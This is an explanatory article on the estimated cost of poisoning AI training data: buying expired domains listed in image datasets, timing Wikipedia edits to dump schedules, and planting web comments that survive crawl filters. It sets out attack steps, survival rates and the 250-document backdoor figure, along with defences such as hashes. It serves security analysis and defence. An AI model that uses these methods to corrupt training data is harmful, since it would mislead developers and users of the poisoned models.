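# What it costs to corrupt AI training data and evaluations

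## What a cost-to-corrupt estimate measures

A cost-to-corrupt estimate is a published figure for how much money, or how many countable actions such as edits or votes, an attacker needs to change a dataset, a model or a test result in a stated way. Companies train AI models such as chatbots and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, much of it copied from the public web. Buyers and researchers compare the models by their test scores and public rankings. Anyone can contribute to many of the sources behind the training data and these results, so someone who wants to promote a product or hurt a rival can try to change what a model learns or how well it appears to perform.

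Attacks on training data predate estimates of what they cost. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Most of the large literature that followed assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get anything into a web-sized dataset. One way was to buy expired web domains, and those that served 0.01 percent of the images in a well-known collection cost 60 dollars.

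The practice of pricing attacks comes from computer security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. On this view, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the expense over ten or more thefts. Cost to break is a minimum across all attackers and methods, while each estimate for AI data covers only one method that one team thought of.

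### Where outsiders can write

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let visitors add comments or edit pages they do not own. Anthropic warns in a summary of poisoning research that any such text might end up in a model's training data. A crawler collects the pages by following links and saving copies. The non-profit Common Crawl gives its copies away, and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Outsiders cannot edit those copies, so they can only change a page before the crawler saves it. The makers of some image datasets instead publish a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images later, and whoever controls an address on that day decides what the user gets from it.

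Next, filtering software strips menus and advertisements from each page, drops duplicates and pages in the wrong language, and scores the rest for quality. Outsiders have no write access at this stage, but some developers publish their filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes an attacker who can run a draft through the public tools before posting it.

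The remaining data goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually mix in other material. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists text that other models wrote and datasets both public and private, alongside material from the open internet. Outsiders can influence pretraining only through those sources.

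Fine-tuning then turns the raw model into an assistant, using a much smaller and cleaner set of example answers. Contractors often write these answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could become one of those contractors, though few people have studied how feasible that is. Next, the developer collects human preference labels, for which people compare answers and mark the better one, and trains the model toward the kind of answer they chose. Each participant in these two stages can write or label a small part of the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately recruit many participants for both.

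Finally, an attacker can corrupt the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and anyone who has seen the questions can repost them where a crawler will find them. A voting leaderboard ranks models by the public's votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

### The basic terms

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers recommending Citroën over Renault and mixed them into the training text of small models. Vassilev and colleagues also count tampering with the training process itself as poisoning, but almost all published prices are for tampering with data.

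A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the standard example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels. An image classifier with this backdoor labels ordinary photographs correctly but gives the attacker's label to any photograph that contains the square. Routine testing misses the backdoor because the test photographs don't contain the square.

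The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. It depends on whether the data is counted in documents or tokens, so it means little without its unit. If ten pages in a million are planted, the rate is 0.001 percent by document. If each of the ten is five times as long as the average page, the rate is about 0.005 percent by token.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, a forum thread where students discuss a benchmark question and its answer contaminates any model trained on it. Because this can happen without an attacker, deliberate contamination is hard to tell from accidental contamination.

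### The formula

Most of the estimates fit one expression:

total cost = fixed preparation + (items needed ÷ inclusion probability) × unit cost

*Fixed preparation* is any one-time cost to the attacker, such as writing software. *Items needed* is the number of planted documents, images, labels or votes that must end up in the final training set or, for votes, the final tally. *Inclusion probability* is the chance that one planted item ends up there. *Unit cost* is the price of planting one item.

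In a made-up example, preparation costs $500, the attack needs 200 documents in the final data, and each planted document costs 5 cents. The total cost then depends on the probability that a planted document is included in the final data.

| Invented case | Inclusion probability | Documents planted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web, ordinary filters | 1% | 20,000 | $1,500 |
| Same, after a new filter removes nine in ten survivors | 0.1% | 200,000 | $10,500 |
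| Attacker owns a source that the dataset always copies | 100% | 200 | $510 |

At a 1 percent survival rate, planting 20,000 documents yields 200 survivors on average, so the attacker falls short about half the time. If each document survives or fails independently, an attacker who wants to be about 98 percent sure of reaching 200 must plant about 23,000. But independence is doubtful, because a filter that recognises one template can remove every copy of it, and planting more copies then doesn't help.

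The unit cost and the probability must refer to the same unit, such as a page tried or a comment planted. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 percent of the crawled pages they sampled. In their simulation, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of the pages carrying them then passed the filters. Multiplying all three figures gives a probability of about 0.13 percent per page tried. That count includes the large majority of pages with nowhere to comment, which cost an attacker almost nothing to try. Multiplying only the last two figures gives about 4 percent per comment planted. A price per comment should therefore be paired with the 4 percent, because using 0.13 percent would overstate the total cost thirtyfold.

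Writing the text has become so cheap that most of the unit cost is for placing it, including accounts, domains and wages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rates of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $0.75 for a smaller version. Output tokens cost more, but at rates close to these, a comment-length text costs a small fraction of a cent.

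The number of items an attacker needs is the hardest input to estimate. If an attack requires a fixed share of the data, its cost grows with the dataset: 0.001 percent of a billion documents is 10,000, and of two billion it is 20,000. If it requires a fixed count, the cost stays the same as the dataset grows. The number also varies by target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that, in image tests, a poisoning budget of 1 percent succeeded every time against the easiest targets and 63.8 percent of the time against the hardest. Raising the budget to 5 percent increased success against the hardest targets only to 72.5 percent. For some targets, there may be no affordable number of items that is enough.

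### Access, influence and a useful result

The 60 dollars is the price of getting data into a training set, not the price of a corrupted model. Carlini and colleagues say they leave the effect on a model to the hundreds of papers already written about it.

The price of influence is the cost of supplying enough data to change the model. The best-known figure comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers put those documents into the training data themselves, so they did not have to pay for access. Anthropic, which took part in the work, argues that access was already the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer.

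A useful result costs still more, because the change must survive later training and then be worth something. Graf and colleagues measured survival by checking how often a model favoured the attacker's brand over its competitor, with 50 percent as the neutral score. After pretraining, a clean model of 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5 percent, and one with 0.1 percent of its training tokens poisoned scored 71.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the difference, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0 and the clean one at 51.3. The smallest model they trained, at 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect (63.9 against 56.5). Nobody has shown whether even less survives in commercial models, which are far larger. Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor also weakened slowly under further clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed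 in the poison.

Corruption that survives may still not make the attacker any money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* discusses this problem under the heading "Access ≠ dollars", using stolen bank passwords as its main example. Passwords are easy to steal in bulk but sell for very little, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and thieves run short of people willing to move the cash. An attacker who wants to profit has to solve this problem, though one who only wants to embarrass a company does not. For a given attack, a useful result therefore costs at least as much as influence, which costs at least as much as the access it requires.

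### How researchers arrive at a figure

The most reliable estimates use observed market prices. Carlini and colleagues looked up what registrars were charging for expired domains and counted the images listed at each one, so anyone could have checked the result. Schechter explains that an actual purchase is better still, because if a tester will sell a working exploit at some price, a criminal could have bought it at the same price, and the cost to break can be no higher. Advertised prices on criminal markets are less reliable. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) argues that the underground chat markets of its day were "lemon markets", in which dishonest traders cheated the others. A buyer who paid the listed price there might have received nothing.

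Other estimates multiply a price by a simulated quantity. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with planted text in saved pages rather than posting on live websites. They ran the pages through one developer's open filters and divided the 250 documents by the probability of getting through. At 0.13 percent, that comes to roughly 190,000 pages tried, or about 6,300 planted comments if the probability is calculated per comment. A reader who knows the price of a comment can convert this to dollars, but the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. The 250 documents also trained models to produce gibberish, and Graf's team found that this kind of poison does not survive when a developer has another model rewrite the web text before training.

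Some cost-to-corrupt estimates are not expressed in money. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) defines the attacker's cost as the total change in the probabilities with which annotators prefer one answer to another. This measure can be used to compare two attacks on the same preference labels, but it does not indicate what an annotator would charge to cooperate.

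Extrapolation is the weakest basis for a cost estimate. For example, *TARE* (2026), a paper on backdoor defences, calculates that an attacker who needs to get 250 poisoned documents past a filter must submit 2,500 if the filter removes 90 percent of them and 25,000 if it removes 99 percent. It concludes that neither is "a barrier at web scale". The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also assumes that the filter catches each document independently and that an extra document costs next to nothing. The second assumption is reasonable for writing a document but much less so for placing it on a site that requires a verified account.

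### What the figures leave out

Skilled labour is the most common omission from these estimates. Schechter's definition includes the cost of discovering the flaw, but the published figures for AI data leave out the salaries of the researchers who discovered it. Later attackers can use the idea for free, but they still need someone competent to carry it out.

The estimates above also leave out failed attempts. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a profit-seeking attacker has to average the gains over all attacks, including failures, and count the cost of finding targets and turning successful attacks into money. Failure is expensive in poisoning because the attacker cannot see which items got through. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor but 100 did not, so an attacker who guessed low would have paid for 100 documents with no effect. None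 of the estimates includes the cost of prosecution or a lawsuit either.

These omissions all make an attack look cheaper than it is. An estimate can also make an attack look more expensive than it is, because an attacker can reuse the same preparation many times and there may be a cheaper method that nobody has published. A figure such as the 60 dollars is therefore a sound upper limit on the price of access by the route it describes, but a poor estimate of the cost of the whole attack, which could be higher or lower.

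The last missing item is delay, which is decisive for some attackers. Anthropic's (2026) training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, dated August 2026, gives the collection period for crawled data as March 2024 to July 2026. Text crawled at the start of that period took more than two years to reach this model. A campaign to favour a product or a candidate may be over by then, and the attacker has to pay for the planted pages long before learning whether they worked.

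## Buying expired domains listed in image datasets

When an image dataset is published as a list of web addresses, an attacker can read the finished list, buy any domains that have lapsed and replace the pictures. Text planted on the open web, by contrast, has to be in place before the crawler arrives. Carlini and colleagues called the image attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different things at the same address. Their 60-dollar estimate is based on lookups and prices from 2022 and 2023, so it describes the datasets as they were then.

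### Why a published list can still change

LAION, a German non-profit, explains in *Questions, answered* that it made its lists by downloading each picture, scoring how well it matched its caption, and then discarding it. Researchers who want the pictures download them again, usually with a free program called img2dataset. A collection of this size takes up hundreds of terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems.

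An outsider cannot alter the caption, because it is part of the published list, but can replace the picture by acquiring the domain. Domain holders pay for a short lease, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name. The new holder can serve any picture at the old image addresses. The downloading program receives a valid image file and stores it beside the original caption. Every download after the purchase gets the new picture, so the attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset. Copies that people made earlier are unaffected.

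Criminals were exploiting lapsed domains long before image datasets existed. Carlini and colleagues cite studies of attackers who bought the domains of defunct banks, or domains that live websites still loaded JavaScript from, and used them to steal data or spread malware. An attacker can target a dataset the same way using only its public list, without a break-in or inside knowledge.

### Deriving the 60 dollars

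The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, also had it on sale in August. They excluded names held by squatters, who buy lapsed domains to resell them, because those purchases are often slow and expensive.

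Next, they ranked the domains by listed images per dollar and added them up from the highest down until the budget ran out. They later included three datasets released in 2023. The shares for sale and the download counts below are minimums.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
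| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
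| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured |

At Google Domains' July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, at roughly 0.15 cents each per year, or about 75,000 in COYO-700M, at 0.08 cents each. The paper's text applies the 60-dollar figure to every dataset in the study, but its table lists only "at least 0.01 percent" of LAION-2B-en even for 1,000 dollars. The figure is therefore best supported for the two datasets named in the abstract.

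The price per image rises with the budget. About 60 dollars buys roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M, while 1,000 dollars buys at least 0.05 percent of the dataset, or about 200,000 images at half a cent each. About 2.9 million of the dataset's images were on expired domains, but most of those domains were either not for sale or hosted too few images to justify their price within that budget.

Attackers can buy a larger share of older datasets because more of their domains have expired, but that share may contain few images. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, 1,000 dollars buys 0.32 percent of the data, which is fewer than 200 pictures at about five dollars each. An attacker who needs a fixed number of images would spend far less per image on a large, recent dataset. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released Carlini and colleagues could already have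 bought 0.1 percent of its images for under 1,000 dollars.

### Who was still downloading

A lapsed domain is useful to an attacker only if people still request images from it. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten older datasets: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 they logged every request and answered it with a "not found" error, so nobody received a false image. The domains received about 15 million requests a month.

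Search engines and other crawlers also visit old links, so the researchers set a rule for what counted as a dataset download. An internet address had to request at least 90 percent of the dataset's images under their control, including at least one from each of the six domains, and at least half of its requests had to be for that dataset. In a typical month, 2,401 internet addresses requested images from CC-3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, but the table lists only 29 downloads. The rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines or fetches only part of a dataset, which is how most people use the billion-image collections.

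Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads across all ten datasets that an attacker could have poisoned. To poison them all, the attacker would have had to buy domains in every dataset. At ten downloads a month, an attacker targeting LAION-400M alone would poison about 120 copies a year, which works out to 50 cents a copy at the 60-dollar price. The value of a copy is much harder to judge, because one can't tell from a log of internet addresses whether a company or a student was downloading, or whether either went on to train a model.

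Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. The squatter wasn't deliberately attacking a dataset, but anyone who downloaded CC-3M images from that domain got an advertisement paired with the original image's caption, which shows that the mechanism works.

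The researchers found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but the evidence there is weaker. They compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, about 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. They would probably have noticed a crude, large-scale attack, but they could easily have missed someone who bought a handful of domains and replaced a few hundred pictures among so many harmless changes.

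### The price of changing a model

The 60 dollars buys only access. The one training test that Carlini and colleagues ran implies a different price for changing what a model does.

The researchers trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on LAION-400M. An attacker cannot rewrite the captions, so they searched for captions that already suited their purpose. To make the model mistake one particular picture for an apple, for example, they would find 1,000 entries on buyable domains with "apple" in the caption and replace all 1,000 pictures with the chosen one. They did this for ten labels, each with its own picture.

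Their other goal was to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The filter comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion and uses a CLIP model to recognise sexual and other unsuitable content. The researchers used each of ten harmless pictures to replace 1,000 images that the LAION-400M list marked as unsafe. They made all these changes in their own copy of the data and trained a single model on it, because training a separate model for each target would have been expensive.

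The 1,000 images for each target are 0.00025 percent of the dataset, one fortieth of the share that the 60 dollars buys. The model mislabeled 60 percent of the chosen pictures, and the filter rejected at least 90 percent of the harmless ones. These rates are rough because each test had only ten targets. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 percent to almost 90 percent.

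For each goal, the domains cost at most 1,000 dollars in total. With ten targets, that averages up to 100 dollars per wrong label, or up to about 170 dollars per success if four attempts in ten fail. At 1,000 images per target, each image costs up to 10 cents, more than sixty times the price in the headline estimate. The price is higher because the attacker needs images with suitable captions. The domains with the most images per dollar host pictures of all kinds, and few of their captions will mention apples.

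Even this price assumes that the victim trains on every picture they download. LAION originally kept only pairs whose picture matched the caption reasonably well. Repeating that check after downloading might remove many of the swapped pictures, but the experiment as described doesn't include it.

### Content hashes and the data they discard

Dataset makers can cheaply defend against this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash beside each image's address. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different hash. The downloading program can recalculate the hash and discard any file that does not match. An attacker can still buy the domain, but this check reduces the chance that a replaced image enters the training set to practically zero.

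Checking hashes also discards harmless images, because websites often recompress images, crop them or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC-3M again and compared it with the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to prevent an attack that nobody had yet observed.

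A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when an image is resized or compressed, so using one would save much of this data. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But they offer little protection against deliberate changes, because an attacker can design a picture with the same hash as the original.

Publishing hashes does not guarantee that anyone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig both had cryptographic hashes, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' makers, six of the collections in the table added hashes of the image files: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, whose signature appeared on 77 percent of the traffic to their domains. That one change could protect most users if they switch the option on.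 LAION-400M's makers kept the hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that it was missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade, and from three more that appeared after their first draft. Their reply is a persuasive account of common practice, though not every new dataset lacked protection. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of up to 12.8 billion image addresses, included a hash for each image, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning."

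### What has changed since 2023

The largest dataset in the study is no longer available in its original form. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, blocked a copy of the old list and directs visitors to its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released in August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024). Users must now give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

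LAION had calculated the hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, but later also used them to find illegal images. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images, and LAION compared them with its own without opening any pictures. It removed 2,236 links this way. Heise's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the new list gives a hash for each image along with its address.

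LAION argues that the hashes also keep unknown images out of a dataset rebuilt from the list, which is true only for users who check their downloads against the hashes. LAION assembled the list in the summer of 2022 and calculated the hashes months later. An image replaced in between could have a valid hash, unless LAION worked from copies it had saved earlier.

Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, so all its links are now at least four years old, and the clean-up that LAION describes did not include removing lapsed domains. The list is still in use, and LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part shows 4,269 downloads in a month. These are downloads of the list, so they cannot be compared with the image downloads that Carlini and colleagues counted.

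More recent attempts to rebuild image datasets suggest that links have continued to decay. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports downloading less than 90 percent of the DataComp images sought. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports trying 371.8 million DataComp addresses by April 2026 and obtaining 76.1 percent of the files. For 2.9 percent of the addresses, or 10.9 million, the host name no longer existed.

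That is about four times the expired share in LAION-400M in 2022, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over three months, whereas a single failed download can reflect a temporary fault. A dead host name is also not necessarily for sale, because a company that switches off one section of its website still owns the domain. The 10.9 million addresses are therefore best treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could buy. Oh and colleagues did not ask registrars for prices, so their count does not update the 60-dollar figure.

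Their figures indicate that the researchers were almost certainly not enforcing the hashes that DataComp supplies. The four most common reasons for losing an image were that it was too small, the server refused access, the page was missing, or the host name was dead. A failed hash is not among them, so it can have accounted for no more than 2.9 percent of the addresses tried. In CC-3M, by comparison, 62 percent of the surviving images failed a hash check after five years. *Theia* (2026), a project that rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster images from its list of links, describes a check that each file arrived complete, but a picture swapped by an attacker would pass that check.

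Oh and colleagues report that developers of image generators now routinely discard the original captions and have a model write new ones from the downloaded pictures. This change since 2023 may have done more than hashes to prevent the apple attack. The attack depends on a false picture being paired with an old caption, so the false association disappears if the captioning model describes the picture accurately. An attacker who controls the picture could still try to mislead the captioning model, but that would be a different attack with its own cost. Models trained on the original captions remain exposed.

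The practice of publishing lists of links has spread to text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) released an index of 122 million documents from German university websites, citing LAION-5B as a precedent. They withheld the text because European law is unclear about redistributing such collections. In August 2026 they tested how much of it a user could recover. Only 36 percent of the web pages and 40 percent of the PDF files could still be downloaded. The host name no longer worked for 13 percent of the pages and 14 percent of the PDFs. Few of those names are likely to be for sale, because the crawl stayed within about 150 university domains, and a dead name will usually be an abandoned section of a university's site.

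In the same test, the amount of data lost to hash checks depended on what was hashed. Of the PDFs that the researchers could download, 56 percent were identical to the archived file, compared with 38 percent for CC-3M. But the index identifies documents by a hash of their extracted text, and the software that reads the PDFs does not always extract the same text twice. Only 8 percent of all PDF records and 5 percent of web pages reproduced the stored text exactly, so requiring an exact match would discard nearly the whole collection.

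Dataset makers can avoid the problem by hosting the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this and cites as one reason that other people can change what an open-web link leads to. The makers pay for storage and traffic, but no one can alter the collection by buying a domain afterwards. They are free to host the images because these are in the public domain, unlike most pictures on LAION's lists.

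## Editing Wikipedia and posting comments before a crawl

Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control of the pictures on it. Anyone can add text to Wikipedia or a blog's comment section, but other people may delete it and a developer's software may filter it out. Each addition costs almost nothing, so the attacker's total cost depends mostly on the probability that an addition ends up in the training data. Researchers have estimated this probability for both Wikipedia and blog comments without planting anything on a live site.

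### Timing an edit to Wikipedia's copying schedule

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead offers downloadable copies of the whole encyclopedia, called "dumps". Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later and more varied collection of training text.

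Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next dump. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker who knows when the dump will copy a page edits it just beforehand. Editors may revert the change on the live site an hour later, but the dump keeps it.

When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's dumps in 2022, it was easy to predict when an article would be copied. Copying of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, published live progress reports. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. The programs ran at almost the same speed every time, so one dump was a good guide to when each article would be copied in the next.

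The dumps do not list those times, but the researchers could infer them from the public edit history. If a dump contains an article's 2:10 edit but not its 2:50 edit, the program copied the article between those times, and the edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. Most predictions for the next dump were right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers added another 30 minutes for uncertainty in the inferred times and concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copy.

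They then measured how long bad edits last. They identified reversions among all edits made between January 2021 and June 2022 by searching the editors' notes for words such as "revert" or "rv". About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32 percent took more than an hour, which raised the average to 2.5 hours.

An attacker's edit enters the dump only if it is made before the page is copied and isn't reverted first. With the timing that best balances these two risks, at least 6.5 percent of edits would have ended up in the dump. This figure is far below 32 percent because the researchers assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the timing was uncertain. They counted an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and as exposed to reversion until the latest possible one.

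The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as the probability that an edit gets into a dump than as the share of English Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how Carlini and colleagues describe it. To poison that share, an attacker would have to edit every article once. Getting 250 edits into a dump would take about 3,850 attempts.

The researchers doubt that anyone could corrupt 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the internet addresses of vandals. Their estimate leaves out both obstacles, but it also leaves out some of the attacker's advantages. The attacker could repeat an edit after each reversion, and the data on delays cover only edits that somebody reverted, so a change that no editor notices would be more likely to end up in the training data than the estimate implies. These advantages probably matter more than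 the bans for an attacker making a few dozen edits, but probably less for one making thousands in a day, who would need a large supply of accounts and internet addresses.

The researchers repeated the calculation for Wikipedias in 35 other languages, and 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so an attacker can predict the copying times more precisely. Where people edit rarely, as in Slovak and Slovenian, the edit history gives only wide intervals for the copying time. The cautious method then produces low estimates, so the lowest estimates are not good evidence of safety. Developers of multilingual models tend to rely more on Wikipedia, and one version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia text, in 104 languages.

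### Random order, a holding period and the 2026 changes

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes to Wikimedia's researchers, who acknowledged the vulnerability. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot tell when the program will reach an article and has to keep the edit in place for the entire job. If the job takes 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, random order would protect about 89.5 percent of articles. This assumes that the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit each time.

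The other fix is to delay the release of each copy and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent, so an attacker with perfect timing who wanted 250 surviving edits would have to make 2,500 instead of 500. Only trusted moderators' changes can count, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Neither fix helps against an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

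Wikimedia has since changed how it makes its copies, known as dumps, but the changes it describes include neither a random order nor a holding period. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records a January 2026 decision to drop the mid-month dumps and release a second set of files from a new system. Attackers now have half as many chances a year, but each dump remains the latest one for longer, so a poisoned copy could reach more users.

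The old system still produces the standard file of current articles, and one of the engineers wrote that there was no plan to remove it. If that system still works through the articles in order, an attacker can time edits to its progress much as before.

The new files come from a different process. Engineers keep a table with the current version of every page, which they update daily and use to help make the files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). Edits typically reach the system after about an hour, and daily and monthly comparisons with Wikipedia's databases find any that it missed, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. These comparisons check that the copy matches the site, so they would preserve a malicious edit that was still live. The 6.5 percent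 estimate does not apply to the new files, because it depends on how precisely an attacker could track the old programs' progress through the articles. A daily update at a fixed hour might even be easier to predict.

Developers can also get Wikipedia's text elsewhere, so an attacker who times an edit perfectly for one copy may still miss developers who use another. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* directs users who want finished web pages rather than editable source text to the foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. That service has released a dataset of English and French articles for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026.

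### From a comment to a training set

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. About 97 percent of the documents available for it come from Common Crawl's copies of the web. Graf and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant text in ordinary web pages, and chose comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the share of pages with comments by the rates at which planted text survives extraction and filtering.

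In a scan of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, 3.4 percent had comments. The program used for Dolma 3 had an extraction rate of 71.9 percent.

The 5.5 percent of pages that pass filtering get through three stages. Simple rules, which reject pages for problems such as a blocklisted address, unusual length or too much repetition, let through 28.8 percent. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a test for English, and 47.1 percent of the English pages passed a quality test.

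At the resulting success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker must try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. About 184,000 of those pages have no comment section, which the attacker can see before writing anything, so the attacker only has to post about 6,300 comments.

The 6,300 comments still include some on pages that aren't in English, which an attacker could easily avoid. The English test rejects about six in ten of the pages that reach it. If English pages pass the other filters at the average rate, an attacker who posted only on them would need about 2,600 comments.

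The choice of page matters more than the comment's wording because the filters evaluate the whole page. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had passed, but this did not significantly increase the share that survived filtering. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality test with a score far above the threshold. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments.

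The weakest part of the estimate is whether an attacker could post to these pages. The 3.4 percent is the share of pages that display comments, and some of those sites will have closed the discussion, hold new comments for approval or block automated posting. The researchers tested automated posting on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2 percent of the pages with comments. Every method they tried worked, but their test sites had no moderators and used default settings that allow anonymous comments.

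In a separate and larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, accepted posts without an account. An attacker who didn't create accounts would still need 6,300 comments, but would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post them. At the same rates, Common Crawl's August 2026 collection would contain about 16 million pages that accept comments without an account. The method starts from pages that the crawler has already saved, so it doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker has posted.

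Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more data than all of Wikipedia. This is correct, but it makes the attack look more practical than it is, because reaching 0.13 percent would require posting a comment on every page that accepts them, about 73 million comments in total.

### Why advertisements failed

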